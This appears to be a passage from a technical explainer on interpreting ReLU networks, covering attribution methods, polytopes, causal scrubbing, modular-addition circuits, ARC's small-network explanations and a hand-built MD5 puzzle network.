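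For example, let the first neuron compute h = ReLU(10x) and the second ReLU(h − 5). At x = 0.6, the estimates are 6/10 = 0.6 for the first neuron and 1/1 = 1 for the second, which gives a safe range of 0.6. But the second neuron turns off at x = 0.5, only 0.1 away. Croce and colleagues measure the distance to a region's edge by dividing by the length of the neuron's weights in terms of the original input, which here gives the correct distance of 1/10 = 0.1.

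### When the inputs cancel

Contributions are most misleading when the inputs cancel before the ReLU. At (1, 1), both pre-activations of the difference network are 0, so both neurons are off and the formula is 0x1 + 0x2 + 0. The gradient, which lists the coefficients, is zero for both inputs. Neither input seems to matter, but changing either by 1 changes the output from 0 to 1.

This happens because the region where both neurons are off is just the line x1 = x2, which has no width. The formula is exact on the line but does not hold for any step away from it. At that point the network has no gradient, and the zeros come from the convention that a ReLU with a pre-activation of 0 counts as off.

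Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023), in *CAFE*, use this problem as their main example. Their network computes XNOR, the opposite of XOR, which is 1 if two binary inputs are equal. We can write it as

1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1).

At (1, 1) the output is 1, all of it from the output bias. Five widely used attribution methods each gave both inputs a score of zero. One was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input. With (0, 0) as the reference, this line runs along x1 = x2, where both neurons are off. Whether an input appears to matter depends on the choice of reference, since with (0, 1) the method would give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.

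CAFE stands for "Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations". It keeps separate positive and negative scores for every input and another pair for the biases. A setting called conflict sensitivity determines how much of a cancelled effect to retain. With the setting at its maximum, the calculation for (1, 1) is:

1. In the first neuron, x1 contributes +1 and x2 contributes −1. They cancel, but CAFE keeps both scores.
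2. The output weight of −1 reverses them, so x1 gets −1 and x2 gets +1.
3. The second neuron has the opposite input weights, so it gives x1 a score of +1 and x2 a score of −1.
4. The output bias gets +1.

Each input ends up with scores of +1 and −1, which correctly shows that both inputs contributed and that their effects cancelled. All the scores add up to 1, the network's output.

Attribution methods can also overstate an input's effect. In a small network with GELU activation, gradient-based scores for two inputs were −8.52 and 8.69. The second input could have raised the output by at most 0.16, because GELU levels off for negative sums. CAFE gave that input +0.16. But with conflict sensitivity at its maximum, it also gave the first input +49.16, an estimate of the effect that input would have had without the second. A user who mistook such a hypothetical effect for an actual one would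 be badly misled.

Dejl and colleagues found that CAFE gave the most accurate scores on artificial data with conflicting features. It also had the best overall fidelity (agreement with the model's behaviour) on four standard datasets and a model that predicts hospital deaths. Conflicts matter in medicine, for example, where a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug to reduce fever. An explanation that scored both facts zero would hide the reasoning a doctor would want to check.

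### A network as the difference of two convex functions

CAFE tracks positive and negative effects through a network in which they still cancel. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) instead splits a trained ReLU network f into two networks, g and h, with f = g − h, so that nothing cancels until the final subtraction. Both g and h are convex, meaning they bend only upwards, and monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output.

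The split relies on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

Here a is the sum of the positive contributions to a neuron, and b is the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. The new network carries both max(a, b) and b forward instead of subtracting b from a and clipping the result. The next layer combines these pairs using only positive weights, and swaps the two members of a pair wherever the original weight was negative. The network subtracts only once, at the output.

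For the difference network, this gives g = 2 max(x1, x2) and h = x1 + x2. The stripe network is already a difference of two convex functions, with g = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h = 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

| Input | Difference network, g − h | Stripe network, g − h |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

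Both networks output 0 for (0, 0) and for (1, 1), but the split distinguishes (0, 0), where there is no input, from (1, 1), where the inputs cancel. In the difference network, the hidden activations alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, because the hidden neurons are off in both.

The split is not unique, because adding the same convex function to g and h leaves their difference unchanged. Zimmermann and Loho's recipe, applied mechanically to the stripe network, gives 4 − 4 at (1, 1) and 2 − 2 at (0, 0), because it carries the bias of −1 as an extra positive amount on both sides. The size of g therefore does not measure the evidence for a class, and comparisons are meaningful only within one fixed split.

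In deep networks, the two sides grow very large because nothing inside them cancels. Zimmermann and Loho keep the activations manageable by shifting or scaling them. For the gradients, they subtract a correction whose size depends on a number α. There is no correction at α = 0, and at α = 0.5 the result is a multiple of the original network's gradient.

They then used the split to produce heatmaps of the parts of an image that matter for its classification. SplitGrad uses only the corrected gradients, and SplitCAM multiplies them by the activations. The Pointing Game test measures the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lies on the labelled object. On 566 ImageNet photographs and the image classifier VGG16, SplitCAM scored 0.938 and the best existing method scored 0.887. On ResNet18, another image classifier, the best scores were practically equal, at 0.972 and 0.971. In a test that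 removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how fast the class score falls, the existing method LayerCAM did slightly better on VGG16.

The effect of α shows how much of this success the exact split can claim. These are Pointing Game scores for one version of each method on VGG16:

| α | SplitGrad | SplitCAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (original gradients) | 0.898 | 0.868 |
| 0.40 | 0.947 | 0.938 |
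| 0.35 | 0.956 | 0.933 |
| 0.30 | 0.889 | 0.613 |
| 0 (uncorrected split) | 0.401 | 0.855 |

Mixing the two kinds of gradient gives the best results. Without the correction, SplitGrad did worse than random heatmaps, which scored 0.458. The versions in the table also handle max pooling in a way that does not preserve the convexity and monotonicity of g and h. The heatmaps are useful, but they are not read directly from the exact split.

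A third method, SplitLRP, traces a class score back through the split network in proportion to each contribution. It has a more serious problem, because its heatmaps cannot explain what the final layers contribute to the decision. When the researchers replaced the weights in the last three layers of VGG16 with random numbers, the ranking of pixels in the heatmaps hardly changed.

Zimmermann and Loho also used MNIST to train networks that were built from the start as differences of two convex functions, g and h. In one design, g received the image and h received its negative. The gradient of g then highlighted the strokes present in a digit, and the gradient of h the missing ones. Contributions of the form wᵢxᵢ cannot show missing strokes if the background has the value 0.

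### Softening the switches

The gradient can also change abruptly between neighbouring regions. In the difference network, it is (1, −1) at (1.1, 1) and (−1, 1) at (0.9, 1), so a small change in x1 reverses both signs. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, argues that this switching adds noise to the gradients of deep networks and hides patterns the networks have learned.

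His remedy, the excitation pullback, leaves the network's output unchanged but replaces each on-off switch in the gradient calculation with a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the pre-activation. Neurons that are barely on then count for less, and those that are barely off still contribute. With the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z/0.6)) as the switch, where z is the pre-activation, the two neurons get 0.54 and 0.46 at (1.1, 1) instead of 1 and 0, and the pullback is (0.08, −0.08). At (0.9, 1) it is (−0.08, 0.08). The pullback changes gradually between these points, while the gradient jumps.

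Softening the switches does not prevent cancellation. At (1, 1), both switches are at 0.5, the two neurons' weights cancel, and the pullback is (0, 0), the same as the gradient.

Satkiewicz tested the method on the pretrained image classifiers ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121. He changed the pixels of a photograph in five small steps along the pullback for a chosen class. The changes looked like recognisable features of that class, whereas changes along the ordinary gradient usually look like noise. That people can recognise these features suggests, but does not prove, that the network uses them.

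A later version of the work, with Roberto Corizzo and Marcin Pietroń, adds measurements, including infidelity. This is the error in using an explanation to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. On ResNet50, infidelity averaged 83.3 for gradients and 6.0 for pullbacks, though it varied greatly between images. For the two ReLU networks in this version, pullbacks were better in 33 of 40 comparisons across several measures and procedures. A gradient is exact only within one region, and input changes large enough to matter usually leave that region, so a softened average over nearby regions plausibly predicts better.

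Satkiewicz describes the network as a collection of paths to explain why pullbacks might reflect the network's real reasoning. A path runs from one input coordinate through one neuron in each layer to the output, and is active if all its neurons are on. Ignoring biases, each active path contributes its input coordinate multiplied by all the weights along the path, and a logit is the sum of these contributions. If the set of active paths for each input stopped changing during training, the rest of training would only adjust the weights of a linear model whose features are the paths.

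His path stability hypothesis is that activation patterns largely stabilise during training and that the final network's pre-activations encode them. If it is true, the network's decisions come mainly from a kernel machine, which is a classifier that is linear after a fixed transformation of the input. The pullback then points roughly along that classifier's gradient.

The hypothesis remains unproven. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used a fixed set of validation inputs to measure how many neurons switched on or off between consecutive passes through the training data, and found some instability. It suggests that some switching may help a network to generalise. Patterns that switch early in training could still settle later. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) reviews earlier measurements of activation patterns and describes how and when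 the patterns stabilise as an open question. Even if they do stabilise, the softened switches may not recover them correctly.

### Regions as units of description

All these methods use regions to explain single predictions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) claims more broadly that regions are better basic units than neurons or directions for describing what a network has learned. The paper studies the polytopes (flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions) that the later layers divide a layer's activation space into.

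The argument begins with polysemantic neurons and directions, which respond to several unrelated things. A direction also has no limits: doubling an activation vector leaves its direction the same, but it may turn neurons on or off in later layers. The paper derives three predictions and examines them in image classifiers and language models:

- **A polysemantic direction passes through several regions that each have one meaning.** The researchers grouped similar activation patterns and inspected the images or texts in each group, including texts from the language model GPT2-Small. They report that polytopes can identify regions with a single meaning where directions cannot.
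- **Boundaries between polytopes reflect boundaries between meanings.** The researchers moved in a straight line between the activations for two images and measured the density of the boundaries along the way. They conclude that this density does reflect changes in meaning.
- **Polytopes determine the range over which a direction keeps its meaning.** To study this, the researchers scaled activation vectors up and down and plotted the density of boundaries at each length.

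The stripe network illustrates the third prediction. At (0.5, 0.5) it outputs 1 ("different"). Doubling the input to (1, 1) keeps its direction but moves it across the line where the second neuron turns on, and the output becomes 0 ("same").

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a random network has polytopes. Their existence therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything, and a pattern in the boundaries is evidence of learning only if training produced it. The objection applies to the first two predictions. Similar inputs tend to have similar activation patterns under almost any weights, so groups of patterns might contain similar images even without training.

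The paper's terms suggest a partial answer to the objection that random networks also have polytopes. It compares single polytopes to atoms and groups of them to molecules, and it attributes meaning to the groups. A random network need not group inputs by meaning. The same objection applies to directions, which also exist in any network. For both polytopes and directions, the useful comparison is between a trained network and an untrained one.

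Özkan and Hirsch made such a comparison on the tumour data and found that training moved the switches towards the gap between the classes. This supports a form of the second prediction that Nanda's objection does not undermine, though only for one small dataset and for boundaries in the input space. GPT2-Small also has the problem that its polytopes are approximations, because its GELU activation has no sharp boundaries.

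The toy models of superposition suggest that directions and regions describe different parts of the same mechanism. In the triangle of three features, the directions identify the features, but the readout also depends on which output neurons are on. Researchers have not yet established whether regions describe large networks better than directions do. To find out, they would have to compare how well each predicts a trained network's behaviour on new inputs, with an untrained network as a control.

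## What has been found by taking trained networks apart?

Researchers usually explain how a network works by guessing what each neuron or group of neurons does, then checking whether the network behaves that way. They have made the most progress with small networks trained on artificial tasks, where the right answer is known for every input.

### Three tests of an explanation

The simplest way to test a claim about a neuron is to read the weights. In the stripe network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), both neurons have a weight of 1 on each input, which refutes the claim that the second neuron responds only to x1. But weights do not show which inputs occur in practice, and the combined effect of hundreds of weights is hard to see in a larger network.

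Ablation means replacing a neuron's output with a constant, usually zero. It can show that a neuron matters. Setting the second neuron of the stripe network to zero raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the outputs for the other three binary inputs unchanged. An ablation that has no effect proves less. At (1, 1), both neurons of the difference network are already off, so setting them to zero changes nothing, even though the output depends on their being off.

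The third test is causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*. It treats a hypothesis as a statement about which activations we can swap without changing the network's behaviour. If a neuron supposedly carries the same information for two inputs, its activation for one should work equally well for the other.

The first neuron of the stripe network counts the active inputs, and swapping activations shows that it doesn't compute OR. If it did, its activations for (0, 1) and (1, 1) should be interchangeable. They are 1 and 2, and replacing the 2 with the 1 at (1, 1) changes the network's output from 0 to 1 − 2 = −1.

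Whether the test exposes the false claim depends on what the researcher measures. Under the earlier threshold of 0.5, outputs of 0 and −1 both mean "same". The opposite swap, at (0, 1), changes the output from 1 to 2, and both mean "different", so someone who checked only the predicted classes would accept the false claim. A very weak hypothesis can also pass. If no two inputs are equivalent under it, it permits no swaps and cannot fail.

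### A hidden rule in an image classifier

In February 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper posted two trained networks as challenges. The first was a convolutional network that sorted MNIST digits into two classes by a secret rule. Casper said that the rule was simple and that the network followed it on 95.58% of test images. He also gave one image of a 1 as a hint. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved this challenge.

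The last hidden layer had 200 neurons. Reducing each image's activations to two numbers kept about 90% of the variation, and plotting these numbers gave a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms. Images generated to strongly activate each neuron showed a 1 for the neurons responsible for one arm, and its negative, with light and dark reversed, for those responsible for the other. 48 neurons detected the 1, 31 detected the negative, and 121 did nothing useful.

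They used this to work out a rule that subtracts 0.5 from every pixel of the hint image, multiplies the result pixel by pixel with the image to be classified, and adds up the products. The image belongs to class 0 if the total lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Because the network makes mistakes, even Casper's own rule would agree with it on only about 95.6% of test images. Casper confirmed the solution.

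The rule tests whether the total is within about 4,772 of the band's midpoint, which is about −12,534, as a pair of ReLUs with a tolerance would. One group of neurons responds to totals above the band and the other to totals below it. Both groups raise the logit of class 1 relative to class 0, and the network predicts class 0 when neither responds.

Ablation first gave a misleading result. Setting the detectors of the negative to zero put almost every image in class 1. Unlike ReLUs, these neurons had resting values below zero, so zero counted as a partial detection. The researchers then replaced each activation with the neuron's lowest value on the dataset. Without the detectors of the 1, the network's labels for images resembling a 1 matched its original labels only at chance level, while its labels for images resembling the negative hardly changed. Removing the detectors of the negative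 had the opposite effect.

The causal-scrubbing test replaced the activations of all 200 neurons at once. Unused neurons got their activation from a random image. A detector that should be inactive got its activation from another image for which it should be inactive, and a detector that should be active got its activation from an image with a similar total. The network kept 93% to 94% of its original labels as long as the totals were within about 1% of each other. The two classes are almost the same size, so random labels would have matched about half the time.

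This is strong evidence for the three groups of neurons. But the test measured only the predicted labels, and it doesn't explain how the earlier convolutional layers detect a 1. The task was also designed to have a simple rule.

Casper's second challenge used a transformer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find its labelling rule but argued that finding it would be intractable. Casper therefore marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk, according to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*.

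### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition with a fixed number of possible answers, like adding hours on a clock. If there are 59 answers, 0 to 58, then 50 + 20 gives 11. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that had learned this task. For each of a few frequencies k, the network represented each number a as the point (cos(ka), sin(ka)) on a circle. The logit of each possible answer c was close to a sum of terms cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

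To combine the separate waves for a and b, the network seemed to multiply them:

cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb) = cos(k(a + b))

Nanda and colleagues ran every possible input and found that the outputs of the ReLU layer fitted this account. They did not explain how a layer of ReLUs could multiply. Lawrence Chan, who worked on that study and on a later one, suspected that the layer used a difference of squares:

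xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Each square is a smooth curve that a few ReLUs can approximate with straight pieces, and the subtraction cancels x² and y². This would work, but it is not what the later study found.

That study is by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. It examined transformers whose attention was fixed, so that they simply averaged the waves for the two numbers. For the cosines, the average is

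½(cos(ka) + cos(kb)) = cos(k(a − b)/2) × cos(k(a + b)/2),

and the sines work the same way. The result contains the sum a + b, but at half the necessary angle, so the ReLU layer has to double the angle. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had described this method in 2023 and named it the "pizza" algorithm, as opposed to Nanda's "clock". They too had checked the doubling only by running every input.

Yip and colleagues found two regularities in the weights of a network with 59 possible answers and 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, shifted by an angle φ that differs between neurons. Its output weights follow the same frequency, shifted by 2φ. Apart from the neuron's strength and a factor that depends on a − b, its contribution to the logit of c is

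ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ).

The shifts are spread around the whole circle, so the sum of the neurons' contributions approximates the integral of this expression over φ, once around the circle. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve.

To calculate the integral, let s = k(a + b)/2 and t = kc.

1. Replace φ with θ = s + φ. The expression becomes ReLU(cos θ) × cos(2θ + t − 2s). A full turn covers the same area wherever it starts.
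2. Expand the second factor into cos(2θ) cos(t − 2s) − sin(2θ) sin(t − 2s).
3. ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ, while sin(2θ) has opposite values there. The sine terms cancel.
4. ReLU(cos θ) is zero except between −90° and 90°. The area under cos θ × cos(2θ) in that range is 2/3.

The integral is therefore (2/3) cos(2s − t), which equals (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), the wave that the logits need. It depends on clipping. If we write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2, the first half contributes zero over a full turn and the second half contributes the entire 2/3. (An appendix of the paper prints these two values in swapped order.)

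A small version with four possible answers shows how the sum works. Let each step from one number to the next be 90°, and use eight neurons with shifts of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. For 1 + 1, three neurons are on:

| Neuron's shift φ | Output | Contribution to 0 | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225° | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 270° | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 315° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
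| Logit | | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The correct answer, 2, has the highest logit. For the answers 1 and 3, two active neurons cancel after the ReLU.

None of the three neurons identifies the answer 2 by itself; only the sum over neurons does. The neuron with a shift of 270° is also active for 1 + 0 and 2 + 1, whose answers are 1 and 3. It is inactive for 3 + 3, whose answer is also 2, and the neurons with shifts of 45°, 90° and 135° produce the same four logits instead.

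Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) concluded in an earlier workshop version, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, that this overturns the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches for features. The finding does disprove that idea as a claim about all neurons. But it comes from one kind of network, so it doesn't show how common such joint computation is, and other networks do contain switches, such as the two groups of detectors in Casper's image classifier.

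### Where the integral falls short

The small version fails for 2 + 0. The points for 2 and 0 lie opposite each other on the circle, so their average is zero, every neuron is off, and all four logits are equal. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite and leave only a weak signal at that frequency.

Yip and colleagues found that the trained network compensates for this. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, with a shift of 2φ + 180°. In the small version, this second wave turns on the neurons at 90° and 270° for 2 + 0. The logits are then in the ratio −2, 0, 2, 0, so the correct answer again has the highest logit.

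The second wave also explains why the network's logits fit the clock formula better, even though the network averages its inputs as in the pizza algorithm. The clock formula explains 98% of the logits' variance, compared with 86% for the pizza formula, which includes the factor that weakens the signal for opposite points. When the researchers kept only the |x|/2 half of each ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. The x/2 half, which contributes nothing for the main wave, carries the correction from the second.

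When the researchers ran all the inputs, the neurons' approximation of the integral had an average error of 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also calculated an upper limit on the error from the weights alone. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the width of a rectangle and the position of its neuron limit that rectangle's error. The limits were between 48% and 70%, which is better than the 100% error of guessing zero but 11 to 16 times the actual error.

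The limits are loose partly because the neurons are not evenly spaced. For one frequency, the average gap between neighbouring shifts was 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049, about what random placement would give. Wide and narrow gaps partly offset each other in the sum, and the researchers could not find an efficient way to account for this.

They trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of these, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies. For those first 100 networks, the actual errors were below 10% for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency. The integral therefore describes most, but not all, of the trained networks well.

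### Finding the second-largest number

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, as test cases for understanding networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has done the most work on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

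These are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The hidden neurons start at zero, and each new number x updates them:

new h = ReLU(W × old h + v × x)

The network has no biases. After the last number, a linear layer turns the hidden values into one logit for each position. ARC measures accuracy on random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

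| Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

With two numbers, x0 and x1, the second-largest is the smaller. ARC gives hand-set weights that solve this task perfectly. After the second step, the two hidden neurons equal ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1), the same pair as in the difference network. The output layer subtracts one from the other, which keeps the sign of the difference.

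The trained version is slightly lopsided. If x0 is positive, its neurons compute ReLU(x1 − p·x0) and ReLU(r·x0 − x1), where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. Take p = 0.8 and r = 1.2, and subtract the first neuron from the second, so that a positive result means x1 is smaller:

| Range of x1 | Neurons on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| above 1.2x0 | first | 0.8x0 − x1, always negative |
| between 0.8x0 and 1.2x0 | both | 2x0 − 2x1 |
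| below 0.8x0 | second | 1.2x0 − x1, always positive |

Negative values of x0 give three more regions of the same kind. All six are wedges with their tips at the origin, because the network has no biases. The network is always correct in the four outer wedges, but it can make errors in the two middle ones, where both neurons are on and the coefficients of x0 and x1 must be equal. If r were 1.201, the decision boundary would be x1 = 1.0005x0 instead of x1 = x0, and the network would misclassify inputs in the sliver between the two lines.

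In ARC's trained network, the two coefficients match to within about one part in 2,048. The slivers in the two middle wedges therefore cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, measured by angle. This predicts one error in about 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate.

The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and has more regions than the smaller network. ARC used approximate symmetries between the regions to avoid checking each one separately. ARC considers this network more or less fully understood, though it is less certain of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that is 99.99% accurate, better than the trained one.

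### Why 432 parameters are too many

ARC has explained five of the 16 hidden neurons in the 432-parameter network. Four of them, after rescaling, follow approximately these rules:

- neuron 2 becomes the sum of the old neurons 2 and 4;
- neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4);
- neuron 6 becomes ReLU(old neuron 2 − x);
- neuron 7 becomes ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4 − x).

For the sequence 4, 6, 1, 5, they take these values:

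| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if all the numbers are negative. Neuron 7 gives the gap between that maximum and the latest number. Neuron 6 gives the same gap but leaves the previous number out of the maximum. After the 1, for example, it ignores the 6 and gives 4 − 1 = 3. Neuron 5 leaves out the number before that instead. These leave-one-out maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum.

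A hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons can compute all ten leave-one-out maxima and reach 99% accuracy. The trained network has 16 neurons, so it cannot match this design neuron for neuron. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not interpret. The rules for the first five are only approximate, and the errors grow when the explanation of one neuron relies on that of another.

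Two readers who commented on ARC's post got further. One found that the signals entering neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 were close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depended on how long ago the largest number had arrived. The weighted sum explained 99% of the variance, but the reader had only partly worked out how the network's weights produce this pattern.

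The other, Martin Keane, set all the numbers except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. Ablating almost any neuron lowered accuracy. The pattern of on and off neurons was fairly stable after the largest number had arrived, so Keane could multiply the masked weight matrices into a single linear map for each pair of positions, as for the linear regions of an ordinary network. When the second-largest number came before the largest, one direction of this map explained 87% to 93% of the variance in the logits. When it came after, three directions explained 94% to 98%.

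### Predicting accuracy without running the network

ARC does not accept such findings as a full explanation unless they lead to a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. Such an estimate is deduced from the network's structure, as in the calculation with the two slivers, rather than obtained by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. The comments on the 432-parameter network describe patterns in its activations but do not derive its accuracy from the weights.

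ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic methods with a network that outputs 1 for each of 100 random inputs. The samples suggest that it outputs 1 for practically all inputs, but a mechanistic method would support that conclusion only if it found a reason in the network's structure. Structure can also reveal probabilities that are too small to estimate practically by sampling. If an output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

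ARC scores a mechanistic estimate by its mean squared error for a given amount of computation. For the 432-parameter network, one run takes about 2,900 multiplications, and an estimate from 1,000 runs is typically off by 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to be at least as accurate with the same 2.9 million multiplications. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the resulting networks.

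For the 10-parameter network, the mechanistic estimate easily beats sampling, because sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to detect an error rate of one in 13,000. For the 32-parameter network, ARC roughly matched sampling. Nobody had matched sampling for the 432-parameter network when ARC published it, and ARC posed doing so as an open challenge.

A stricter score, surprise accounting, measures how many coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. Each yes-or-no fact that someone has to look up in the weights costs one bit. The explanation of the 10-parameter network costs about 40 bits:

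| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2¹¹ in both middle wedges | 22 |

ARC calls an explanation full if it requires no more bits than the bits of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. It considers 40 bits a plausible match for this network. Checking every region in this way would not work for a much deeper network, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the explanation could require more bits than the weights contain.

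This standard is harder to meet than giving a convincing account of what neurons do, but it doesn't measure human understanding. ARC expects the explanations of large networks to be as large as the networks and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would process them. Someone could therefore meet the standard without being able to say what any neuron does, or know a lot about some neurons and still fail it, as with the leave-one-out maxima. ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach.

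An explanation could meet a simple version of the standard just by stating the network's average output. To prevent this, ARC requires an explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

So far, ARC's methods have done better on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates a network's average output by following a probability distribution through the layers. For a single ReLU whose input has a standard normal distribution, the average output can be calculated without sampling and is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. In a wide random network, the inputs to later neurons are also close to normal, and the method tracks the most important deviations from a normal distribution.

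For random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets. Some reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They were often slower in practice, because ARC had not optimised the code. ARC has since launched a contest to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

These results do not carry over directly to trained networks, because training can make particular combinations of neurons matter in ways the method does not track. ARC hopes to give the method extra information about those combinations, updated during training, but has not yet shown that this works.

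### A network that hides a password

The trading firm Jane Street built a network by hand as a puzzle. It shows what the same methods can and cannot reveal about a network with a precise design, though it is not evidence of what training produces. The network reads a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input. Solvers had all the weights and had to work out what the network was for. Following the gradient does not help, because the gradient is zero where the output stays at 0.

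Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle. All the weights were whole numbers, so he realised that someone had set them by hand. The last two layers, which were the easiest to read, compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets that are visible in the biases. They use the equality test with weights 1, −2 and 1. A bias of −15 then acts as an AND gate, so the output is 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

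The rest of the network had about 2,500 linear layers. Alex first tried to find the input with a computer solver. He removed neurons that only copied a value, merged duplicates, and bypassed ReLUs that never clipped anything. This reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish. A second kind of solver got stuck too.

Alex then noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which reminded him of hash functions. A hash function turns a text into a fixed-length number that is easy to compute but very hard to turn back into the text. He ran some texts through the network and compared the values just before the final test with the results of several common hash functions, and found that MD5 matched.

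The match failed for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex traced the failure to a circuit in the first seven layers that stored the text's length incorrectly. Jane Street had not known about this error. Testing only short texts would have supported the claim that the network computes MD5, which is false for longer texts.

Knowing the mechanism did not reveal the password. If we treat MD5's results as random 128-bit numbers, a given text matches the target with a probability of about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. We can get this estimate immediately from the structure, whereas sampling would never find a match. Jane Street had left hints that the password was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, then found the answer with a longer list.

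## Do networks that classify alike use the same hidden features?

An explanation of one trained network may not hold for another, even if both give the same answers. XOR is a small enough problem that we can measure how often this happens. Theiss and colleagues found six kinds of solution with two ReLU neurons. They trained 1,000 such networks from different random starts. The loss fell below 10⁻¹² in 296 of them, and these formed six clusters.

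The table lists the six solutions, rewritten for inputs of 0 and 1 and rescaled so that the score is ½ when the inputs differ and −½ when they match. Here d = x1 − x2 and s = x1 + x2.

| Family | Score for "different" | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) − ½ | 83 |
| Difference | 2 ReLU(d) − ReLU(d + 1) + ½ | 25 |
| Difference | 2 ReLU(−d) − ReLU(1 − d) + ½ | 32 |
| Sum | ½ − ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(1 − s) | 88 |
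| Sum | ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) − ½ | 34 |
| Sum | ReLU(2 − s) − 2 ReLU(1 − s) − ½ | 34 |

The difference network with a threshold of ½, in the first row, accounts for 28% of the converged networks, and the stripe network, in the fifth, accounts for 11%. Another solution, the most common, measures how far the sum of the inputs is from 1.

Every hidden neuron in the first family depends only on the difference of the inputs, and every one in the second depends only on their sum. Theiss and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and a different training algorithm or range of starting weights could change the counts.

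### Comparing two hidden layers

Researchers often compare hidden layers using similarity tables. For each pair of inputs, they multiply the two hidden outputs neuron by neuron and add up the products. They then correlate one network's table with another's, leaving out the entries that compare an input with itself. Neuroscientists use the same method to compare networks with brain recordings.

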